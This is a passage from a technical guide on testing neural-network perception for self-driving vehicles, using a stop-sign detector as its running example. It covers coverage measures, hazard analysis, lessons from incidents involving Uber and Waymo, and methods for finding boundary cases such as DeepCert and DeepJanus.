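The numerator counts the *t*-way combinations that appear in *B* but not in *A*. Suppose that the stop-sign team's training images cover 150 pairs, and that recordings from a new city contain 120 pairs, 12 of which are missing from the training images. The difference is 12 / 120, or 10%, and the 12 missing pairs are a useful guide to which new images to collect. In the other direction, the difference is 42 / 150, or 28%, but this is much less of a worry because it only means that 42 of the training pairs do not appear in the city recordings.

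Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, describe a case where such a comparison could have helped. They trained a network to detect aircraft in about 22,000 images of Southern California, and its performance dropped significantly on about 10,000 images of Northern California. Kuhn, in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, reports that a network trained on the smaller northern set did not lose accuracy on the southern images, and attributes this to the difference in coverage. This explanation is plausible, but two regions are a very small sample, and their images may differ in ways the chosen features do not record.

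### Whether uncovered combinations predict failures

In a more controlled experiment, Cody and colleagues trained a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones, 10,000 at each angle. They described each image by four features: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, the density of the ink, and its position on a map of 25 regions. A second network, which had learned to compress upright digits, produced the map. They counted an image as uncovered if any of its six pairs of feature values was missing from the upright digits.

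| Rotation | Accuracy, all images | Uncovered images | Accuracy, covered | Accuracy, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 161 | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 375 | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 1,683 | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 17% | 3,152 | 21% | 9% |

The network performed clearly worse on uncovered images at every angle. The particular pairs also mattered. When Cody and colleagues counted every image in a region as uncovered if the region contained at least one uncovered image, the gap shrank from 25 percentage points to 11 at 30 degrees and reversed at 90 degrees.

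However, most of the failures were on covered images. At 30 degrees, the network made about 2,300 errors on covered images and fewer than 200 on uncovered ones, because so few images were uncovered. A team that looked only at uncovered combinations would have missed more than 90% of the errors.

The result also depended on the choice of features. In initial experiments without the map of regions, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotation hardly changes the ink density or whether there is a loop. Someone who did not expect rotation might not have included a feature that reacts to it.

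The measure a deployment team would naturally calculate, the share of pairs in the deployment data that are missing from the training data, also predicted accuracy poorly. As the rotation angle rose from 15 to 90 degrees, this share stayed between 5% and 10%, with no clear trend, while accuracy fell sharply. The reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images, rose from 4% to 28%. A low coverage difference between deployment and training data is therefore weak evidence that a network will be accurate in deployment.

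Cody and Freeman looked for the same effect in six data sets of measurements and categories, including wines, rice grains and breast tumours. They trained three kinds of classifier on ten random splits of each data set. For each classifier, they separated the test examples it got right from those it got wrong, and calculated the share of training combinations missing from each group, taking features two, three and four at a time. The two shares differed in nearly every case, which Cody and Freeman take as evidence that coverage can be used to predict errors.

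Group size may explain much of this difference. An accurate classifier misclassifies few examples, and a small group contains fewer combinations than a large one, whatever caused the errors. Consistent with this explanation, the difference grew with accuracy and was close to zero only for a yeast data set on which one classifier was right 48% of the time, so that the two groups were about equal in size. A fair comparison would use groups of equal size.

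Cody and Freeman also tried transforming the features so that examples of different classes lay further apart. In 10 of 18 comparisons, at least one of three such methods widened the difference in coverage. For rice grains, even the best method narrowed it in all three comparisons. Transformed features no longer correspond to conditions such as rain, so a team cannot tell from a gap in their coverage which images to collect.

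*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* compared how well situation coverage and random testing found faults planted in a simple simulated vehicle. The results were similar, with a very slight advantage for situation coverage. A similar experiment at a simulated junction, under varied environmental conditions, found no advantage.

These experiments support using coverage to find gaps in a data set, but not treating the coverage percentage as a measure of safety or expecting a covering set to find many more faults than a random set of the same size.

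### Tagging existing recordings

To calculate coverage, a team has to know the level of every feature in every image. Some levels are easy to obtain. For example, the team can calculate the angle of the sun from the time and the vehicle's position and heading. Damage and obscuration are harder, because a person or a program has to inspect the sign.

In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of tagging for 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds from a fleet of self-driving vehicles, using tags for 68 types of traffic conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path. They used 8,000 of 10,000 labelled scenes to adapt Gemma-3-12B, a model that processes images and text. The adapted model tagged the other 80,000 scenes, and they trained a much smaller network, SCOUT, to reproduce its tags. SCOUT is fast partly because it reuses internal data that the vehicle's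 perception software has already calculated, instead of starting from the camera images.

Yildiz and colleagues compared both models with the labels of the 2,000 scenes they had held back. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result:

| Method | F1 score | Time per scene | Time for 80,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | – | 10–15 minutes | At least 13,000 hours of work |
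| Adapted Gemma model | 0.84 | 69.4 seconds | About 64 days on one graphics card |
| SCOUT | 0.80 | 7.3 seconds | About a week on one graphics card |

The time saving is large, but the accuracy is less certain than it looks. A mostly automated program produced the 10,000 original labels, although Yildiz and colleagues treat them as human ones. The F1 score of 0.80 therefore measures how well SCOUT agrees with that program, and people might have chosen different tags. The stop-sign team would also need tags for rain, fog and damage, so it would have to train its own tagger and measure that tagger's accuracy.

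Tagging errors matter most for rare combinations. Suppose that none of 100,000 recorded images shows heavy fog, but the tagger wrongly reports it in one image in 1,000. About 100 images will then have a false fog tag, and if one of them shows a badly damaged sign, the team will count the pair "heavy fog and badly damaged sign" as covered. SCOUT's average precision was 0.82, so almost one in five of its positive tags was wrong. A person should therefore check the images tagged with each rare pair, which is manageable because there are few of them.

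### What full coverage leaves out

A team that covers all 183 pairs with 17 images has learned very little about any one of them. If the detector misses 20% of badly damaged signs in heavy fog, it will pass a test with a single image of that pair four times out of five. The team needs 11 independent images to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one miss. The images count as independent only if they show different signs in different places. Cody and colleagues also warn that testing each combination once may be inadequate.

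Attributes outside the list, such as distance in the stop-sign table, don't affect the percentage, so a team could photograph every sign from 10 metres and still report full coverage.

Wiesbrock objects that combinatorial methods ignore how often each condition occurs, so their results are not valid without statistical information about the place where the system will work. He makes the same criticism of projection coverage, whose weights express importance, not frequency. The failure rate in the tests can be much higher than the rate on the road. In a 17-test set that covers every pair, heavy fog must appear at least four times, once with each level of rain. A detector that always fails in heavy fog, and only there, will fail at least four of the 17 tests, or about 24%. On a road where heavy fog appears in one frame in 1,000, it would fail in 0.1% of frames.

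Wiesbrock is right that nobody should report a pass rate from a covering set as a failure rate on the road. Coverage instead shows whether the team has left any listed combination untested, and a sample that follows real frequencies may well leave out the rare ones. Alexander and colleagues add that estimates of frequency are uncertain. A team that wants to ignore situations rarer than one in a million might need to estimate a situation's frequency at one in 100 million before it can safely leave it out.

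A team can use both, first collecting enough images of every combination and then weighting the results by frequency, as in the cats and dogs example. If the detector misses three of ten badly damaged signs in heavy fog, the team has found a weakness that needs investigating, and the frequency of such signs on the route shows how often it will matter.

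## Collecting known problematic inputs

A test set that covers every pair of conditions includes light fog about as often as evening sun behind a sign, even if the detector handles light fog but often fails on backlit signs. Test teams therefore also keep a list of inputs they already have reason to suspect will cause errors. They can find some before any failure occurs by systematically asking what could spoil an image. Others come from accident records, people who do the same job as the detector, and errors in earlier tests. An entry becomes a test case once someone specifies the scene, the correct output and the rule for passing.

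### Asking what could spoil an image

Safety engineers in the chemical industry use a method called hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP). A group lists the parameters of each part of a plant, such as flow or temperature, and combines them with guide words like "no", "more" or "reverse". For "no flow", the group asks what could stop the flow and what would happen next.

*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applies this method to computer vision by following information from the scene to the program's output. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, bounces off objects and reaches an observer (the camera), which turns it into data for an algorithm. The paper treats single objects separately from groups of objects, and the camera's optics separately from its electronics, which gives seven places where information can be lost. Together, these places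 have 52 parameters. The paper uses 17 guide words, of which seven are standard and ten describe space and time, such as "close" or "faster".

At least three people worked through each place, and the group then compared results. Some of the 52 × 17 = 884 combinations meant nothing, while others had several meanings. After a year the group had 947 entries. The table shows six of them, with a possible test for the stop-sign detector added to each:

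| Place and parameter | Guide word | Hazard | Possible stop-sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | Overexposed objects | Full-beam headlights close to a reflective sign |
| Object, reflectance | As well as | Glare that disturbs recognition | A wet sign with a patch of sun on it |
| Group of objects, reflectance | Close | Confusion of a reflection with the real scene | A stop sign reflected in a shop window |
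| Group of objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Confusion between identical objects | Stop signs on both sides of the lane |
| Camera optics, aperture | Where else | Confusion of a lens reflection with an object | Low sun that puts a bright polygon in the image |
| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | Loss of detail in dark areas | A shaded sign below a bright sky |

Most entries in a hazard list are irrelevant to any one task, so a team has to filter them first. Zendel and colleagues did this for stereo vision, which estimates distances from two cameras. Six experts rejected 552 entries as irrelevant and could not judge another 106 from the images alone, which left 289. The 194 image pairs examined from KITTI, a widely used set of road scenes, contained 76 of these hazards, or about 26%. Each of the 213 missing hazards is a rough specification for a new image.

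They also checked whether the hazards made the task harder. They ran six stereo-vision programs on three data sets and compared the error rate across the whole image with the rate in the areas the experts had marked. The rate in the marked areas was higher in all 18 comparisons, by factors of 1.05 to 2.23. Randomly placed boxes of the same size gave about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the areas does not explain the difference. The evidence is weaker for the KITTI data set, because the laser scanner that supplied the correct distances often failed on the same dark or reflective surfaces. None of the six programs was a neural network, so the experiment does not show whether the same hazards make the task harder for neural networks.

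### Scoring each hazard separately

Zendel, Honauer and colleagues tested that in *WildDash* (2018) on networks that label every pixel of a driving scene as road, person, car and so on. They reduced the hazard list to ten groups, including blur, overexposure, dirt or reflections on the windscreen, and particles such as fog, rain and snow. They then picked frames from dashcam videos from many countries and rated each hazard in each frame as absent, slight or severe.

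A network trained only on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from Germany and Switzerland, scored 63.8 on the Cityscapes validation images and 15.4 on WildDash. The score is the mean intersection over union, as a percentage. The best of the three networks they tried, trained on 18,000 images from around the world, reached 29.8 on WildDash. For each hazard, they calculated that network's score separately for frames with none, low and high severity, and combined the three scores into one measure:

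impact = 1 − min(low, high) / max(none, low)

An impact of 0.5 means that the hazard halves the score. Four of the ten results show how useful this is, and also where it misleads:

| Hazard | None | Low | High | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 |
| Blur | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 |
| Particles | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 |

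The score falls by almost half in overexposed frames, so a team with this network should collect scenes with low sun first. The blur result is less convincing because the network did best on the most blurred frames. The formula still gives blur an impact of 0.08 because it uses the lower of the "low" and "high" scores. This part of the benchmark has only 141 frames, so the groups may also differ in ways unrelated to the hazard. Comparing the same scene with and without blur would be more reliable. The impact of particles may be low because the group is too broad. It mixes heavy rain and fog with slight snowfall, and the WildDash team planned to split it.

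Which hazards reduce performance most depends on the network. In later results on the WildDash website, particles reduced one network's score by 42%, windscreen effects by 39%, and overexposure by only 11%. These results use a different score from the table, so the sizes of the reductions are not directly comparable. A team can reuse the list of hazards, but it has to measure which ones most affect its own network.

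### Triggering conditions

A hazard in an image is dangerous only if it makes the vehicle behave dangerously. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, deals with dangerous behaviour that occurs when nothing is broken, and uses the term "triggering condition" for what sets it off. ASAM, a standards body for vehicle testing, describes such a condition in *EVOLVING LANDSCAPES OF COLLABORATIVE TESTING FOR ADAS & AD* as one that starts a system reaction that may lead to a hazardous event.

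For the stop-sign detector, low sun behind the sign could be a triggering condition. The underlying weakness might be too few backlit signs in the training data, and the hazardous behaviour is entering the junction without stopping. Writing out this chain helps testers see that the test should follow the whole approach, from 80 metres to the stop line, because a miss in one frame does no harm if the detector finds the sign in the next. The system passes the test if it detects the sign early enough for the vehicle to brake.

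ISO (2022) divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Known problematic inputs belong in area 2 as long as they lead to hazardous behaviour. When developers fix a problem, the scenario moves to area 1, but it should stay in the test set in case the problem returns. Area 3 is the hardest to deal with because people cannot write tests for conditions they have not thought of. According to Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024 Review*, the standard requires teams to accumulate knowledge to make this area as small as possible.

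However, Wan (2025) points out in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* that no mature method exists for finding triggering conditions systematically. Wan proposes an ontology that links scenarios, weaknesses and hazardous manoeuvres. Such a tool can help engineers notice links they have overlooked, but the engineers still have to supply the knowledge, some of which comes from accidents.

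### Learning from incidents

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its final report in 2019 that the vehicle's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it did not recognise in time that she was walking into the vehicle's lane. Uber had not designed the system to expect pedestrians outside crossings, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

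A sequence in which someone pushes a bicycle across several dark lanes, with no crossing nearby, is a better test than photographs of people pushing bicycles at night. Photographs would reveal missed detections, but the sensors did detect Herzberg. Even the correct label is debatable, as in SCSC's example of the person walking next to a bicycle. The vehicle passes the sequence test if it tracks the person's movement and brakes in time, whichever label it uses. Testers can also vary the walking speed and replace the bicycle with a pram, a wheelchair or a shopping trolley.

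A recent case involves Waymo's self-driving cars and school buses. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights and extends its stop arm, a small stop sign on the side of the bus. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus. Schools in Austin later documented 19 violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one of them, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

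Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars stopped or slowed for the buses but set off again too early. Their software included features for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. These features had not caused this behaviour until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software wrongly classified some cars as blocking a priority vehicle, and they drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations from this behaviour. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and decided on a recall in December.

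Photographs of school buses would not have exposed this problem, because the cars had already responded to the buses. The recall report implies a test in which the car stops for a bus and must stay stopped until the bus turns off its lights and folds in its arm. Testers should vary the length of the wait and include other priority vehicles, since the software's mistake was about blocking one. They also need to rerun the test for every release, even if developers have changed only the prediction software.

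The fix did not end the incidents. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one on 12 January 2026, in which a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The test for the earlier fault could easily have passed, because this time a person made the mistake. This incident calls for another test, in which the remote worker gives the wrong answer and the car must stay stopped as long as its own cameras show an extended stop arm.

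In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further investigation covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said its fix was complete. The regulator has not yet determined their causes. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. Whatever NHTSA finds, the same situation had already led to the same violation for at least two different reasons. Organising incident tests by situation is therefore better than organising them by cause, as is keeping them after the first cause has been removed.

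Incident records also depend on which situations are monitored. The bus in the January incident had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arm, but few other traffic situations are recorded this way. If the records contain many more school-bus violations than missed stop signs, the difference may partly reflect where the cameras are.

### Conditions that people find hard

Experienced drivers, pilots and radiologists can name difficult conditions before a network fails in them. Paterson and colleagues propose asking domain experts which combinations of conditions are particularly hard for human drivers or earlier autonomous systems. For example, they add images of partly hidden signs in fog and low light to the verification set. They also want to show that the detector is at least as good as a highly competent driver at spotting stop signs in fog.

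That comparison requires measuring people as well as the detector. Testers could show drivers a video of the approach and record the distance at which each driver recognises the sign. If good drivers recognise it at 45 metres and the detector only at 30, the detector fails the comparison.

Experts still overlook failures specific to neural networks. SCSC warns that networks can rely on shortcuts that are not apparent to humans. For instance, a detector might partly use the grey post that holds up most stop signs, and miss a clearly visible sign fixed to a wall. The team has to look for such weaknesses in the network's errors.

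### Finding groups of images with high error rates

A detector that misses 5% of signs on average may miss 20% in a group of similar images, called a slice. If the images already have tags for weather, light and so on, a program can search for such groups, a process called slice discovery, by calculating the miss rate for every tag and combination of tags and listing the highest.

Some slices have high miss rates by chance. Suppose that the detector misses 5% of signs in all conditions and that each slice contains 40 images. The chance of eight or more misses in a given slice is about 0.07%, but the stop-sign features have 847 groups of three levels, so a search through all of them would produce about 0.6 such slices on average. The team should therefore collect new images for each suspicious slice and measure the miss rate again. The original images cannot confirm a weakness, because the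 program picked them for their high error rate.

Tags can reveal only the conditions that somebody thought to record. To find others, engineers can use the numbers that the network calculates for each image shortly before its final output. These numbers are usually similar for images that the network processes in similar ways, so a clustering program can use them to group the images. A person then looks at the groups with the most errors and tries to name what their images have in common, such as red brake lights in front of the sign. Some groups will have no obvious common feature, but when a group does, the team can add that feature to the list of attributes and collect more examples.

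Finding those examples by hand in months of video is slow. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, 2022) describes experimental classifiers that pick out frames with visual hazards, used to help build WildDash 2, a data set of more than 5,000 driving scenes. A stop-sign team could use a similar filter, but should also inspect some of the frames it rejects, because the filter may miss the same difficult scenes as the detector.

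### Selecting tests by the defects they reveal

Sahu and Carlan combine several of these sources in a procedure based on defect-based testing, in which software engineers design tests around kinds of mistake that recur. It has four steps:

1. Choose a way of measuring or extending the test data, and identify the kind of defect it could reveal.
2. Apply it, and add new images if the data falls short of the target.
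3. Run the component on the new images. A fall in performance indicates that they are useful tests.
4. If necessary, repeat the process with another measure.

For lack of resources, they altered existing images of stop signs and railway track instead of collecting new ones:

| Component and measure | Original images | Change to the images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, share missed | 3.33% | Synthetic snow | 32.6% |
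| Stop signs, share missed | 3.33% | Synthetic images with unusual activity inside the network | 98.33% |
| Railway track, mean IoU | 57.68% | Synthetic fog | 43.87% |

None of the original railway images showed fog, but they still covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels (99.7%) because fog was not among the weather labels.

The procedure's weakness is in the third step, because an image can cause a failure without being a fair test. A miss rate of 98.33% may mean that even a person could not see a stop sign in those images. Synthetic snow has a similar problem, since the network may be reacting to the way a program draws the flakes. Someone who has not seen the results should therefore check that each image is possible within the ODD and that its label is still correct. Testing the network on a few dozen photographs taken in real snow would show whether the miss rate is similar to that for the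 synthetic images.

Sahu and Carlan also suggest using the third step as a filter to control the size and quality of the test set. This is risky if it means keeping only the images the detector gets wrong. Suppose a detector misses 20% of signs in snow and the team keeps 50 of those failures. A retrained detector that is no better in snow, but makes its mistakes on different images, would miss only about 10 of the 50, so the miss rate would appear to fall from 100% to 20%. The team should instead use the first results to decide which conditions to test, and then keep all suitable images of those conditions, including the ones the detector gets right.

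### How many difficult cases to include

Paterson and colleagues expect verification data to over-represent cases that are problematic but realistic. They require training data, but not verification data, to have enough images of every class and to cover all the relevant conditions. They recommend gathering verification data with "an adversarial mindset" while staying within the system's intended use. For the stop-sign detector, they add images at the extremes of each range and images of combinations that people find hard. Where they cannot get real images, they alter existing ones.

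The main reason to collect known problematic inputs is that labelling is expensive. If the detector misses 1% of clear signs and 20% of backlit ones, labelling a hundred more images of clear signs will reveal about one miss, while labelling a hundred images of backlit signs will reveal about 20. Twenty misses are enough to start looking for a pattern, such as a particular angle of the sun.

The inputs collected should be realistic. A sign completely covered in mud is not a fair test, because no detector or person could read it. A half-hidden sign in heavy fog is a fair test if the ODD includes both conditions, even if they rarely occur together. If the ODD excludes heavy fog, the team can still use it to check that the vehicle recognises it is outside the ODD and stops safely, but should report the result separately.

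Difficult cases cannot replace the images that cover all the listed combinations, because the detector also has to meet its requirement in easy conditions. The team should report a score for each condition, since the overall score depends on the mix of images, as it did for the cats and dogs. A later section explains how to correct for the mix when estimating a failure rate.

### Tests in which the detector should find nothing

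Most of these tests contain a stop sign, so a detector that reported one in every frame would find them all. The team therefore needs negation tests, whose inputs must not trigger a detection. For the stop-sign detector, these could include red advertising boards, a stop sign reflected in a window and the folded stop arm of a moving school bus. The team has to decide what the vehicle should do in each case. The detector may reasonably report a stop sign printed on the back of a lorry, since it is a picture of a stop sign, but the vehicle should not brake for it.

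Pairs of images that differ in only one detail are especially informative. For example, a tester can take a photograph of a junction, edit out the sign and run the detector on both versions. If the detector still reports a sign at the empty spot, it is relying on the surroundings. The tester needs to check the editing, because traces of the removed sign could also cause a false detection.

Sahu and Carlan tried a harsher version, adding noise calculated to make their recogniser detect a stop sign where there was none. This worked on 25.82% of the images. They recommend checking whether such artificial inputs could occur within the ODD. Camera noise is very unlikely to match this calculated noise by chance, so the result matters more for deliberate attacks than for ordinary driving.

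The WildDash benchmark has 15 negative test cases of another kind, including an upside-down street, a white wall, camera noise and an aquarium. Ideally, a network should mark such input as invalid. If a correct label is still possible, as for an upside-down road, the WildDash team accepts either that label or "invalid".

This distinction matters for the stop-sign detector, whose only output is a set of boxes. If mud covers the camera, the detector will probably return no boxes, as it would on a road without signs. The detector would pass a simple negation test, but the vehicle might drive through a junction without stopping. For inputs like this, testers should check that some other part of the system reports the blocked camera.

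### Keeping the list useful

A list of known problems covers only what has already gone wrong. In August 2025, testers building a list from past incidents would have had no reason to include a Waymo car that stops for a school bus and then drives off. Testers can widen each entry into a family of related situations, as with the pram and the shopping trolley, and use hazard analysis to add problems that have not happened yet. They also need methods that search for new failures, which the next section covers.

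Once developers use images from the list for retraining, those images are no longer independent evidence, just as verification data isn't once it has been used that way. They are still useful as regression tests, which check that an old fault has not returned. To keep some evidence independent, the team can divide the locations where a problem occurs into two groups before developers see any images, and give developers the images from only one group. When there is only one recording, as after a crash, testers can recreate the situation on a test track with different people, vehicles and lighting.

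Even if nobody trains on the list, developers can overfit to it by using it to choose between versions, as with the twenty candidate detectors. The WildDash team reduces this risk by publishing the correct answers for 70 frames and withholding those for the benchmark. A company can do the same by having a separate group hold the images and return only a score for each condition. Developers can still learn something from the scores, so the group should regularly replace part of the list. It can also compare the detector's miss rate on the old images with its miss rate on new images of the same conditions. If the detector misses 2% of signs in the old backlit images and 8% in a large new set of similar difficulty, developers have probably fitted it to the old ones.

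Engineers can check how complete the list is by recording whether each new failure in service was already described by an existing entry. If 30 of the last 40 failures match no entry, the team should spend less effort refining the old tests and more looking for what the list is missing.

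## Finding and making boundary cases

To find failures that are not yet on the list of known problems, test teams search for boundary cases, the inputs at which something stops working. The stop-sign detector has three boundaries that matter:

| Boundary | Stop-sign example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of the ODD | The thickest fog in which the vehicle may drive | Increase the fog until the detector fails its requirement, and compare that level with the limit |
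| Decision boundary of the network | Two almost identical photographs, with a detection in only one | Search for pairs of similar inputs with different outputs |
| Safety frontier of the vehicle | The last moment at which a detection still lets the vehicle stop in time | Run whole drives, usually in a simulator, and search for dangerous ones |

These boundaries are often far apart. The detector can miss a stop sign in one frame without endangering anyone, while a mistake in other software can make the vehicle drive past a stop sign that the detector found in every frame.

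### Raising one condition until the requirement fails

Paterson and colleagues add more and more fog to the verification images and measure the detector's mean average precision at each level. In their illustrative curve, the score drops below the required 0.90 when the fog level passes 0.5. If the fog never gets thicker than that in normal operation, the team can argue that the detector meets its requirement in fog.

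The fog comes from DeepCert, a tool that Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) describe in a paper of the same name. It mixes every pixel *x* of an image with a haze colour *C*:

x′ = (1 − ε)·x + ε·C

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a single colour. With white haze at ε = 0.5, the red of a stop sign turns pink and its contrast with the white letters halves.

DeepCert finds a breaking level for each image by repeated halving. It starts at 0.5, goes up to 0.75 if the network is still right or down to 0.25 if it is wrong, and continues until the remaining interval is narrower than 0.002. This takes nine trials per image.

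Paterson, Wu and colleagues tried the tool on six networks that read German speed-limit signs. The most accurate network on clear images scored 98.8%, but above a haze level of about 0.7 it was less accurate than one that had scored 98.4% on clear images. The second network was also more robust to changes in contrast. A team that compares networks only on clear images may therefore choose the wrong one for a foggy region. Both networks classified a blank image as one particular sign, which made that class seem almost immune to haze. The stop-sign team should therefore add fog to images without signs too, in case the detector reports signs when fog hides the whole scene.

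A haze level of 0.5 is not much use until the team converts it into visibility. In a common model of fog, light from an object fades exponentially with distance, and visibility is the distance at which 5% of it remains. For a sign at distance *d* in visibility *V*, this gives

ε = 1 − 0.05^(d/V)

A haze level of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres for a sign 80 metres away, but only about 86 metres for a sign 20 metres away. Suppose the ODD allows fog with a visibility of 200 metres. A sign at 80 metres then has a haze level of about 0.70, so the detector would fail its requirement inside the ODD. It would meet the requirement only for signs up to about 46 metres away. The team could train the detector on more foggy images, exclude fog this thick from the ODD, or make the vehicle drive slowly enough in fog to stop within the shorter distance.

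Raising one condition at a time can miss failures caused by a combination of conditions. A detector that works at a haze level of 0.5 in daylight may fail at 0.3 at dusk, so the team should measure the curve again under the other conditions it expects to matter. The team should also photograph some signs in real fog near the level at which the detector starts to fail, because DeepCert's haze is equally thick in front of near and distant objects.

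### What a formal check adds

The halving search can miss a failure. If the network is right at 0.5 but wrong between 0.30 and 0.32, the search moves up from 0.5 and never tests the lower levels.

DeepCert's formal version closes this gap with Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks. Given the network, one image and the haze formula, Marabou searches for any haze level between 0 and a chosen maximum at which a wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. If it proves that no such level exists, the network classifies that image correctly at every level up to the maximum, including those that nobody tried.

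Paterson, Wu and colleagues ran both versions on 30 images with their two smallest networks. Both versions found the same breaking level for each image, so the formal check ruled out hidden gaps but found no new failures. Its guarantee applies only to those images under haze that follows the formula exactly, so it doesn't cover patchy fog, for example.

The stop-sign team may not be able to run the check. Paterson and colleagues warn that formal methods cannot yet handle networks as large as many used in industry. Verifying the position of the detector's boxes would also require a different method. A practical substitute is to test the full range of levels in steps of 0.01, which takes about 100 runs per image and catches any gap wider than one step.

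### Pairs of similar images with different answers

A network's decision boundary can lie within ordinary conditions. Researchers often look for it by making tiny changes to individual pixels, as in the panda example, and measuring the smallest change that alters the answer. This measurement is a poor guide to how well a network tolerates weather. In the DeepCert experiments, two networks tolerated the same pixel change on one image, but one withstood haze up to 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225.

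Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, change the shape of the object instead. Their tool, DeepJanus, converts a handwritten digit into curves, moves the points that control those curves, and draws the digit again. It searches for pairs as follows:

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly, copy it, and change the copy slightly.
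2. Give each image a score, the network's confidence in the right answer minus its highest confidence in any wrong one. The score is positive for a correct answer and negative for a misprediction.
3. Multiply the two scores. If the product is negative, the network is right about one image and wrong about the other, so the boundary lies between them.
4. Save the pair if it differs enough from those already saved. If it resembles a saved pair, keep whichever of the two has the more similar images.
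5. Change the most promising pairs again and repeat.

For instance, if the network gives the right digit 55% and the best wrong one 40%, the score is 0.15. If a small change to the image turns these into 44% and 51%, the score is −0.07, and the pair straddles the boundary. (Such confidence scores can also help a team choose which images to label, as a later section explains.)

To keep the search from finding the same weakness again and again, DeepJanus also maximises

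f₁ = distance to the nearest saved pair − k × distance between the two images

where *k* sets the balance between variety and closeness.

Riccio and Tonella compared a good digit classifier, with 99.11% accuracy, and a poor one, with 84.34%. They showed people 90 misclassified images from the search on each network. People misread 21 of the good network's images and 8 of the poor one's. When they read an image correctly, their average confidence on a scale from −2 to 2 was 0.46 for the good network's images and 1.52 for the poor one's. This is encouraging because a good network should fail only where people begin to struggle. However, people still read 69 of the good network's 90 images correctly, so most of its failures were real mistakes. Only one person judged each image, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

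DLFuzz, a tool that changes pixels directly, did not distinguish the two networks. Riccio and Tonella measured how far the misclassified images were from a neat reference digit. With DeepJanus, this distance was significantly larger for the good network (10.60 against 10.33), but with DLFuzz it did not differ significantly (9.89 against 9.98).

For the stop-sign detector, a team could start with entries from the hazard list and vary the angle of the sign, the position of a branch in front of it and the direction of the light. If the detector finds a sign behind one arrangement of leaves but misses it behind a nearly identical one, the difference between that pair of images shows where to look for a cause. Retraining moves the decision boundary, so the old pairs are unlikely to lie on the new one, and the team has to repeat the search for each version.

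### Where the vehicle stops being safe

To find the safety frontier, testers have to run the whole system and measure how close it comes to an accident. Riccio and Tonella also used DeepJanus for this, with a simulated car whose network steers by camera. They altered the shape of the road and scored each drive by

score = w/2 − d

where *w* is the width of the lane and *d* is the car's greatest distance from its centre. A negative score means that the car has left the lane.

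They trained one version of the network on a single wavy road and another on that road plus 30 more types. They checked the roads at the frontier against American design guidelines, under which a curve for 15 mph needs a radius of at least 47 feet. For the version with less training, 56 of 229 roads met the guideline. For the other version, only one of 142 did, and it exceeded the minimum by less than five inches.

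The better version therefore failed almost only on roads that engineers should not build. This is encouraging, but real roads do not always follow current guidelines, so a team should compare the frontier with the roads in its own ODD. The search also varied only the shape of the road, always with clear weather and no other traffic.

DeepJanus produces a collection of pairs, but a developer also needs to know which conditions the pairs have in common. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) arranges the results on a feature map, a grid whose axes are properties that people can understand. For a stop-sign test, one axis might show how much of the sign is hidden and the other the height of the sun. Each cell holds the most dangerous drive found for that combination. To explore more of the map, the program picks a filled cell at random instead of always starting from the most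 dangerous drive overall. It changes the cell's scene slightly, runs the new scene and puts the result in the matching cell if that cell is empty or contains a less dangerous drive.

In ten hours with the simulated car, DeepHyperion found an average of 140 to 213 failures, depending on the choice of axes, while DeepJanus found about five. These totals exaggerate the difference, because DeepJanus discards similar results. A fairer measure is the number of cells with failures, which, with the best choice of axes, averaged 53 for DeepHyperion and about five for DeepJanus.

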